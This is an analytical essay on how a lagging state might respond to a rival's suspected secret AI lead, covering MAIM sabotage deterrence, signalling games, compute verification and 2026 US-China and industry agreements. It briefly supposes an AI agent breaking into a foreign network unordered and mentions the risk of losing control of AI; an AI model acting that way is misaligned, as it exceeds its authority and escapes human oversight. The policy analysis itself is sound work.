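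The laggard could instead prepare to live with the leader's success. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare in this way by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it. A nuclear-armed laggard could do something similar by dispersing and hiding its forces, which Fearon expects to work even against superintelligence. The laggard wouldn't have to know when the leader would finish, though it might have to accept a weaker economic position for years.

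### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state seeking AI dominance endangers its rivals either way, because it can dominate them if it controls its superintelligence and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has reason not to start. They compare the situation to nuclear deterrence and believe it already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

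Their ladder of escalation runs from espionage and covert interference in training runs, through open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres. They want governments to communicate the ladder clearly in advance, which should make the victim of a limited step less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war. They also recommend placing data centres far from cities and making them more transparent to rivals.

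Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims. The first is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence, by which he means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. The second is that China would be willing and able to stop the project, and the third is that the United States would hold back once it understood this. A Chinese government that shared Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes might reject the first claim, and it would then have little reason to carry out its threat.

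A RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticized the proposal, and Mazarr restated the criticisms in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He does not find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also sees no obvious threshold at which to attack, and he expects the threat to do little to deter a side that thinks it can reach superintelligence first.

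Hendrycks and his co-authors have answers to some of this. Their escalation ladder includes physical attack as well as hacking. They also argue that the data centres of a national superintelligence project would be easy to find and target, and that such a project would struggle to keep secrets because many researchers at American developers have family in rival countries and many others could not get a security clearance. These arguments are reasonable for a project that depends on one enormous site, but much weaker for an industry with dozens of large sites or a project small enough to go underground.

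To get better intelligence on rivals, they propose that states use their ability to sabotage one another as leverage for transparency. AI systems might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, so that neither side had to reveal its methods. But this technology is still being researched, and using it requires the leader's consent. They also warn that rivals will not stand by while a state openly seeks a decisive advantage, but this warning doesn't cover a state that seeks one in secret.

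### A red line that nobody can see

Kennedy could warn the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba because missiles are recognisable and a U-2 could photograph them. A lagging power that wanted to deter a secret AI project would have to decide what to forbid, and AI progress has few events as distinct as the arrival of a missile.

Altman's account of gray areas suggests that rivals exploit unclear red lines. States that wanted land looked for places where the owner might not treat a seizure as crossing its red line, and moved into them.

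Nearly all AI progress is a gray area of this kind. Suppose the laggard announces that it will sabotage any project in which AI takes over the work of AI research. It would have to say whether 26 per cent, the share of research that Anthropic says Claude leads, is enough to trigger sabotage, or whether it would take 50 or 90 per cent. The leader could reply that people still set the priorities, as OpenAI says of its automated research intern.

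The laggard could draw a line that both sides can measure, such as a limit on the number of chips used in a training run, but the leader could get around it. The leader might reach the same capability with fewer chips by improving its algorithms, or do more of its research in smaller experiments. A rule against dangerous capabilities would cover what the laggard fears, but neither side knows how to measure those capabilities.

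The end of the process is not clearly marked either, since Delaney sees no discrete threshold at which a one-week lead produces supremacy. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, so states may contemplate military action, even nuclear action, before a rival reaches it. These states face the problem Bas and Coe describe, of judging a programme from a lack of evidence, and they also have no agreed description of its final stage.

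A lagging AI power has a reason to delay sabotage, which does the most damage once an intelligence explosion is under way. At today's pace, a two-month halt in research sets the leader back two months. If AI has already made the leader's research ten times as fast, the same halt sets it back by 20 months of progress at today's pace. But the leader could then also finish work that would take 20 months at today's pace in only two, and a laggard whose information is two months old would learn of the acceleration just as the project finished.

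Acting too early also has drawbacks. The leader would repair the damage, store copies in more places and hide its work more carefully, much as the 1981 bombing of Iraq's reactor drove that country's programme into secrecy. The laggard would also have revealed some of its methods to gain a delay that it might have needed more a year later.

A defender of MAIM could argue that a vague line may deter a cautious government better than a sharp one, because a leader that doesn't know where the line is may stay well short of it. But the governments in Onishi's failed cases misjudged or discounted their opponents' willingness to fight, and a vague line makes it easier for that kind of government to assume the laggard won't act. It could then advance by the small steps Delaney describes, and at each one the laggard would have to start a crisis over a change that looked much like the last.

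### The beliefs that would make an attack more likely

Whether a laggard would attack depends more on its leaders' beliefs than on the technology. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyze the politics of this decision and set aside whether AGI is technically close. Their framework has four variables: the shift in the balance of power that a state expects, how well preventive measures would work, what the state would lose by taking them, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting.

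They apply the framework to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They base this judgement on reasoning about the scenarios and give no number, so it can't be compared directly with the historical rate of attacks on nuclear programmes. Still, the variables show why the estimate would be low today. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous for the attacker and might only delay the rival's progress, while the shift in power that would justify it remains speculative.

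Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the RAND report's finding that a lagging power is most likely to attack if its leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. This is especially true if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a laggard has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because persuading officials that AI will be enormously powerful might also persuade them that a rival's project is worth attacking.

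Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and the later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do, while a laggard has to guess. Another is that the leader may have better weapons and a weaker target, conditions under which *Unfair fights* found preventive conflict over nuclear programmes more likely.

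The laggard might survive the leader's breakthrough and then be attacked while trying to build its own version. The typology of preventive actions in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* also covers a state that gets AGI first and then faces challengers. A laggard that expected such an attack would have a reason to hurry and to hide its own work, even if it had no intention of attacking anyone.

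### Is a race safe if the rival does not fight?

Katzke and Futerman address their argument to the country tempted to race. Advocates of a race usually assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that states act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, rivals have strong reasons to stop the race before anyone wins it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is dangerous unless the rivals are unaware of the project, deceived about it, or confident of winning.

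All three exceptions are fragile. A rival may discover a project that needs huge data centres before it is finished, and a single defector could reveal it. Deception might last longer, since a commercial AI company can truthfully say that it is building products, but a rival that discovered the deception would trust later assurances less. Confidence in winning keeps the peace only until one side realises that it is losing, and by then it may have little time left to act.

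The list also omits two possibilities. A rival may know about the project but doubt, as Fearon does, that it would be decisive. Or it may take the danger seriously but find no attack that would work without unacceptable consequences. Neither possibility contradicts Katzke and Futerman's logic, because they assume that superintelligence is decisive and accept that fear of escalation might restrain a rival. But both describe the present better than unawareness or deception does, since China knows from American companies' own statements that they are trying to build superintelligence.

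Rendall and colleagues give similar reasons to doubt that a laggard would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either of the two leading countries, both nuclear-armed, going to war over what looks like harmless activity.

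They fear that those conditions could change. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also worry about miscalculation. Governments can't count AI capability as they count missiles, and existing tests measure it poorly, so two sides could each believe they would win a war. Hidden cyberattacks could add to the danger, because a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

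Fear of falling behind in AI might also lead to war without an attack on an AI project. A lagging power might take more risks in an existing dispute. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, the chipmaking island that China claims, more likely to end in war.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that the same type of catastrophe could occur at several stages of AI development, including long after AGI arrives. A laggard that decided not to attack in 2027 might face the same choice again at each later improvement, especially if the leader could not credibly commit to leaving it alone.

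### How officials talk about a rival's lead

Much of the public alarm about a hidden or sudden lead comes from the United States, the country usually considered ahead. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might produce a first-mover advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the US Defense Department, says that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures, while AGI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist at dozens of facilities. He imagines drones killing a country's leaders overnight. Neither man claims that China has a hidden lead now.

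President Trump has spoken more confidently. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written in favour of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. These statements would give a Chinese official some evidence that American leaders believed the winner would gain a great deal and hoped to keep China behind, though they would reveal nothing about a secret project. Under Burdette and Demelash's framework, that evidence could make conflict seem more inevitable.

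There is much less public evidence of Chinese fear. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, calling the narrative of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. But they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, so this may be changing.

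Chinese leaders' silence is weak evidence about what they think. A government that feared a secret American project might not want to advertise that it was behind, and if it planned covert sabotage, it would have strong reason to keep quiet. American statements are also an imperfect guide, since talk of a foreign threat can help companies seeking money or lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. A government that believed a short lead would decide the future would probably not let its rival buy chips that could help close it.

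### War or haste

Racing is likely to be the more common response to a suspected secret lead, because it harms the laggard much less if the suspicion is wrong. In a model of the race by RAND researchers Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, each state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of moving first against the perceived risks. The following version of the model uses invented figures.

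The leader and the laggard each choose to develop AI carefully or fast. A state that goes fast while the other is careful gains 20 from its advantage, and the careful one loses 60. If both go fast, neither gains an advantage. Each state that goes fast also adds some chance of an accident in which each would lose 1,000.

Suppose that chance is 4 per cent, which makes the average loss 40. If the laggard knows that the leader is being careful, it would gain 20 and lose 40 by going fast, so it stays careful. If it knows that the leader is going fast, it loses 100 by staying careful, 60 from falling behind and 40 from the leader's accidents. If it goes fast too, it loses 80 from the two sides' accidents. The laggard therefore does best by copying the leader, but if the leader works in secret, the laggard has to guess what the leader is doing.

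| Added chance of an accident from each fast state | The laggard goes fast if it thinks the chance that the leader is secretly doing so is |
|---|---|
| 1% | Any |
| 3% | Above 25% |
| 4% | Above 50% |
| 5% | Above 75% |
| 7% | It never goes fast |

In the middle rows, both states would prefer to be careful together, but secrecy can prevent it. The leader faces the same uncertainty about the laggard, so a rumour that pushes one past its threshold may also push the other past its own. In the first row, transparency wouldn't help, because each state goes fast whatever the other does. Officials who think accidents are unlikely would place themselves in that row. Participants in the RAND exercises differed in a similar way. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured countering Chinese progress or accelerating American progress, while those who emphasised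 safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

The example leaves out sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes it and reaches a gloomier result, where mutual cooperation would produce the most growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. When he adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, conditions for cooperation can appear. The last row of the table follows the same logic, because a state that expects a serious accident has its own reason to slow down.

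Haste would make accidents more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time, money and staff for keeping AI under human control, and makes it harder for the competing countries to cooperate on it. Secrecy also makes public debate about the risks harder. They quote the MAIM proposal's own warning that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Critics of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), these pressures systematically undermine safety, and AGI development is very difficult to monitor or respond to because it takes place inside commercial clouds.

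None of this proves that fear of a *hidden* lead has already made anyone less careful. American companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry, and politicians who dislike regulation may cite China because it helps their case. Fear of a hidden lead would add to these existing pressures, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

The evidence supports a rough ranking of possible responses by likelihood. A lagging power would almost certainly spy on the leader, and would very probably race harder if it had enough chips. It would probably also ask for talks, though talks would not rule out the other responses. Covert sabotage is much less certain, but a government could convince itself that the leader would not trace the sabotage or would not retaliate strongly. An open attack on an American or Chinese AI project is unlikely while its effects would be temporary and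 the feared danger remains speculative.

That last estimate depends on conditions that could change together. If the laggard got clear evidence that AI was making the leader's research many times faster, its officials would have less reason to dismiss the danger as science fiction. They would also know they had little time left to catch up, so racing, which they would otherwise prefer, would no longer seem adequate.

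## Can the leader make its progress less alarming?

A leader that hides its AI project makes the project harder to steal from or attack. But the less a laggard can see, the sooner it must consider that the project may be nearly finished, and the more reason it has to race or strike. The leader wants the laggard to be unable to interfere and to see no need to, but many measures that serve one aim work against the other.

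In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND sorts the leader's options into three strategies. The leader can protect its project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate so that an attack would do the laggard more harm than good, or reassure the laggard so that leaving the project alone looks acceptable.

The leader can protect the project with concealment, air defences, stronger computer security and spare capacity. These measures work whatever the rival does, so the leader doesn't have to convince anyone that it will carry them out. But it has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can target whatever weak point remains. Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's means of attack as protection, which could start the war that the leader was trying to prevent.

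Threats are easy to make, but they may fail when a rival tests them. A nuclear arsenal probably discourages a rival from bombing data centres. It does much less to discourage a rival from corrupting a training run, because a threat of nuclear retaliation for that would be hard to believe and the saboteur may expect never to be identified. Threatening to wreck the laggard's AI industry might fail too, since a state that was losing the race could welcome damage to both sides' industries.

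Reassurance can make attacking less attractive to a rival by improving the peace it expects if it holds back. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders were strategically desperate and chose a disastrous war over the peace they expected. He suggests that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI might feel similarly. The AI leader could reassure rivals by sharing technology, being more open, or even deliberately leaving its data centres exposed to attack.

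| What the leader does | How it helps the leader | How a worried laggard might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Hides data centres and models | Attackers cannot find them | There may be much more that it cannot see |
| Keeps copies and spare capacity at several sites | An attack achieves less | Mostly harmless, since spare capacity cannot attack anyone |
| Gets better at tracing cyberattacks | Saboteurs expect to be caught | Harmless unless it plans sabotage |
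| Threatens military retaliation | An attack costs more | The forces behind the threat could also attack first |
| Shares technology | Peace is worth more to the rival | A benefit that also makes the laggard stronger |
| Leaves data centres exposed | The rival has less reason for fear | It could punish the leader for breaking a promise |

Mueller considers resilience and better tracing especially attractive because they do little to undermine the other strategies. They make an attack less useful, but they don't reduce the laggard's suspicion because they don't reveal how far the leader has got.

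### What a promise of restraint would need

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. They call using power this way "trampling". The promise is meant for rival governments. Voters and allies matter mainly because they might punish the United States for breaking it.

They adapt a signalling game from Fearon. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the laggard decides whether to attack. If the laggard doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each side would lose 30 in a preventive war, that an aggressive leader values domination at 100, and that a restrained leader values it at zero.

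The leader might try to prove its good intentions by giving something up now, such as an expensive weapons programme. A restrained leader would give up as much as 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 130, because it would avoid the war and then dominate its rival. An aggressive leader would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the laggard learns nothing from the sacrifice.

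It works better to penalize the leader only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive leader has no reason to break its word, so the laggard doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country that already dominated them.

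Patell and Guest identify two changes that could make a promise worthless later. A sum of money that matters now might be trivial to a country made rich by powerful AI, and the country's leaders or their aims might change once domination was within reach. But Vaynman finds in a book on arms control that uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can also make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

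A leader could face a larger penalty for breaking its promise if it put something valuable in another party's hands. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive leader might try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same time. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and switches that would disable American assets if the United States struck first. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

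Other measures need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their AI systems to behave. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike, and could tighten its oversight of secret weapons programmes. Any one of these would be weak, but several together might reassure a rival that was only moderately worried. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could also make rivals think such weapons were coming.

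Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent a strike, because the laggard is uncertain about several things at once. In the earlier example, a strike that always worked was worth making only if the chance of losing 100 was above 30 per cent. Suppose the laggard thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a secret project exists, and an 80 per cent chance that the leader would use the result against the laggard if it does. The combined chance is 40 per cent, so a strike is worth making. If the leader's assurances reduced the 80 per cent to 50, the combined chance would be 25 per cent, and the laggard would do better to hold back, even though it still thought the project was just as likely to exist.

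### Why a hidden project makes this harder

A leader that wants to rule out trampling altogether has to prove that its known AI systems are unable or unwilling to help with it, and that it has no other highly capable systems. A leader with a hidden project could satisfy inspectors on the first point by opening its commercial models to them. It could also appoint cautious officials, sign pledges and spend money on gestures, as an honest leader would.

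The leader would find it harder to prove that it had nothing else. Patell and Guest expect that this might require tracking large amounts of computing inside the United States. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests in his chapter of the collection that a verification system could establish what most of a country's chips were doing and reduce the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level.

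Suppose a leader owned two million chips and inspectors could explain the use of 1.9 million. The other 100,000 might be running a secret project, or they might be spares and bookkeeping errors. If inspectors could explain all but 10,000, there would be much less room for one. An honest leader could reach that point by keeping better records, while a leader with a project on 100,000 chips would have to disguise what those chips were doing through repeated inspections. This makes the accounting a better signal than a pledge. But it would be less informative if a dangerous project needed only a few thousand chips, and it requires inspectors to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Brundage doubts that outside observation alone could show what chips are doing, but hopes that special hardware combined with checks on the software might.

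A leader that had hidden a project and later wanted to reassure its rival with a full account would have to admit to the project. The rival would then learn both that the leader was further ahead than it had seemed and that its earlier assurances were false. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments believe actions over words when the two conflict. Openness is therefore less damaging for a leader that starts early, before it has much to admit.

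*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would require less of the leader. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He also recommends greater openness, better intelligence on rivals, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all a society and an AI industry that could survive an attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one side could impose its will on the other.

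If Mazarr is right about the pace of AI progress, the leader has less to prove, because the laggard could respond to each step as it appeared. A pledge not to attack the leader would also address its reason for hiding. But Mazarr accepts that the two sides trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He also wants openness, which conflicts with his steps for surviving an attack, since those include hiding and dispersing parts of the AI system.

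The leader could partly resolve this conflict by keeping the location of its backup copies secret while letting outsiders test its best model. That would protect the project from attack without leaving the laggard to imagine the worst. Nuclear powers do something similar with missile submarines, whose numbers are widely known but whose positions at sea are secret. The approach would not work if the tests revealed an alarming lead.

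### How openness can backfire

Inspections can reveal more to a rival than whether the leader is keeping an agreement. Arms races waste resources that both sides could save by agreement, yet such agreements are very rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this is because monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and for many weapons no level of monitoring does both. An appendix shows that the main results hold whether one side or both can arm. Vaynman's seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, describes how the information inspectors collect can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

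The earlier invented figures show how this could happen in AI. If a strike would work half the time, it is worth making only when the laggard is more than 60 per cent sure that the project exists. If it would always work, it is worth making when the laggard is more than 30 per cent sure. A laggard that is 50 per cent sure but doesn't know where the leader keeps its backup copies would hold back, because its strike would work only half the time.

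Now suppose inspections reduce the laggard's suspicion to 35 per cent but also show it where the copies are, so a strike would always work. The laggard is less suspicious than before but now has a reason to strike. (The example leaves out the value of the peaceful months that a strike would end.) To be useful, inspections would have to lower suspicion faster than they made an attack easier, so it matters whether inspectors could check a model without learning where its copies were or how it worked.

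Openness can also affect how carefully the two sides develop AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes as foundational, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus care wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's care.

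In the simplest case, two teams have capabilities that each fall at random between 0 and 1, and each team thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team will give up all its precautions to overtake the stronger one, so the stronger team can take only as much care as its lead allows. A lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 means a 20 per cent chance. The average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. Armstrong and his co-authors found more generally that the danger increases with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about their own and one another's capabilities.

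*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that are adopting a dangerous military technology and must trade safety against performance. It compares races in which no state knows any state's capabilities, each state knows only its own, or every state knows them all. It also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance increases the chance of victory. In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities can reduce the danger if states discover that they are far apart and compete less, or increase it if they discover that they are close and cut more corners on safety.

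In both models, disaster happens only by accident and the laggard cannot attack. If it could, the effect of disclosure would be harder to predict. News of a large lead might calm the race, because the laggard could see that cutting corners would not help it catch up, but it would also give the laggard the strongest reason to sabotage the leader. News of a small lead would make an attack seem less necessary and a reckless race more tempting. So neither openness nor secrecy is always safer. The leader would have to judge whether its rival was closer to sabotage or to reckless racing, and it might judge wrongly.

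*The IAEA Solution* models a different use of openness, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact enforces itself because each side keeps benefiting only while it complies. When the rewards for being ahead are large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. Mueller thinks ongoing, conditional benefits like these make reassurance credible. But the leader has to share knowledge worth having, and that knowledge might also help the laggard catch up.

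### Is it safer to go fast?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Brundage give opposite advice about the speed of AI development. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other. She also hopes AGI would help governments forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or a sanction, which might make crises easier to manage.

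Brundage thinks the pace itself is dangerous. In 2025 he noted that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. Outside testers got days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He also argues that the nuclear powers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build contacts between their militaries, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might then feel compelled to attack on incomplete evidence.

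Kreps and Brundage disagree less about a secret project than their advice suggests. Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published evaluations, the scale of training and similar indicators. Her case for speed depends on that assumption, and a fast project that nobody could observe would create the uncertainty she fears. Brundage wants common safety and security standards, ways to verify them, and rewards and penalties that make compliance worthwhile, but he doesn't ask for a halt.

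Speeding up a secret project shortens the ambiguous period but can make the laggard more likely to attack during it. In the monthly example, a laggard that is 40 per cent sure that a project exists, and thinks such a project has a 10 per cent chance of finishing in any month, faces a monthly risk of 4 per cent. That is below the 5 per cent at which waiting stops being worthwhile. If the project moves twice as fast, so that its monthly chance of finishing is 20 per cent, the risk is 8 per cent and the laggard strikes.

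The collection's editors think the disagreement may depend on whether competition makes rivals less open. It probably would, because a company or government trying to win has little incentive to publish its best results. Kreps acknowledges that a state that commits to openness may lose to one that doesn't, and suggests small verifiable steps. A leader following her advice would have to make its progress visible before speeding up.

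### Marking military AI and preparing for surprise

Inspectors can tell a fighter from an airliner, but the same AI system could plan deliveries for a company or an army. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors would have to see so much of a country's economy and armed forces that no government would let them in. Their earlier paper, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), developed the idea by comparing how easily observers could tell civilian from military uses across 150 years of weapons technology.

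One chapter of the collection proposes that governments deliberately make military AI easier to recognise. Rockets offer a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, and kept space launchers above ground because that suited heavy payloads. Neither government made the change to help inspectors, but it made missiles and launchers easy to tell apart. Military AI could similarly use distinctive chips, separate networks or digital watermarks.

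In the same chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that a small "cartel" of leading states and companies set these standards, since a worldwide treaty looks unattainable. Companies might join to keep military customers or to avoid exclusion from a regulated market. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year. Members would also give access to their technology only to those that comply, as the main nuclear exporters do.

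The plan would help with a limited gain, such as the seizure of a reef by autonomous boats, because a rival could see more clearly which systems were military. It would do little about a secretly trained general model, which could sit unmarked in a commercial data centre until somebody put it to military use. The two authors acknowledge this limit in their assumptions. They expect breakthroughs to be fairly public, and they think a cartel could work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from it. A marking rule could still make cheating riskier, because an unmarked military system would be evidence of a violation. The two authors argue that Iran found it harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections.

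Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy prepares a state to withstand a rival's breakthrough, and it works even if the leader reveals nothing. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and want decision-makers to keep as many long-term options as possible whichever course AI takes.

Such preparation would also give a laggard less reason to strike. If it cut the laggard's loss in the monthly example from 100 to 50, waiting would be worthwhile up to a monthly risk of 17.5 per cent instead of 5, and a strike would make sense only if the laggard were more than 60 per cent sure that the project existed. If preparation cut the loss below 30, the laggard would have no reason to strike. A leader that wanted to avoid an attack should therefore welcome its rival's efforts to disperse its forces and secure its networks, even though they would reduce what the leader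 could gain from its lead.

### What governments and companies have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China Agree to "Super Intelligence" Dialogue amid AI Tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US Agree on Trade, AI Cooperation*.

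An incident channel could prevent misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network, for example, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered it. The channel would not reveal a hidden lead, because a successful secret training run is not an incident. The dialogue would reveal one only if the leader chose to discuss it. Patell and Guest class private assurances as cheap talk, but they think regular meetings still help because officials can renew their assurances as circumstances change and find out whether the other side believes them.

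Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within an AI company, would come closer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Endorse Dario Amodei's Suggestion to Slow Pace of AI Development*.

Evaluators with access to every internal model could discover a lead that satellites would miss. A foreign government would learn of it only if the evaluators could publish their findings, and it might not trust experts whom an American company had agreed to admit. The evaluators would miss any government project outside the company. If they published what each company's best internal model could do, but not how it worked, a rival that was behind would no longer have to guess from public products,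 and it would also learn immediately if the lead was large.

On 29 September six American technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without disclosing how capable its best model is, so the accord might not reveal a hidden lead even to the US government.

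Amodei's essay also urged companies to coordinate the pace of AI progress and governments to cooperate globally. Political support is uneven. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

An agreement to slow down would reveal a hidden lead only if the parties verified compliance. Companies would have to show one another, or a referee, what their best internal models could do and how much computing went into research. Without such checks, the agreement could create a secret lead, because a company that secretly kept working through a six-month pause would gain six months on those that stopped. A pause among American companies might still calm a lagging China if Chinese officials believed in it, because it would keep the gap they feared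 from widening. But they would also have to believe that the US government was not continuing the work in a classified project, which companies' promises could not rule out.
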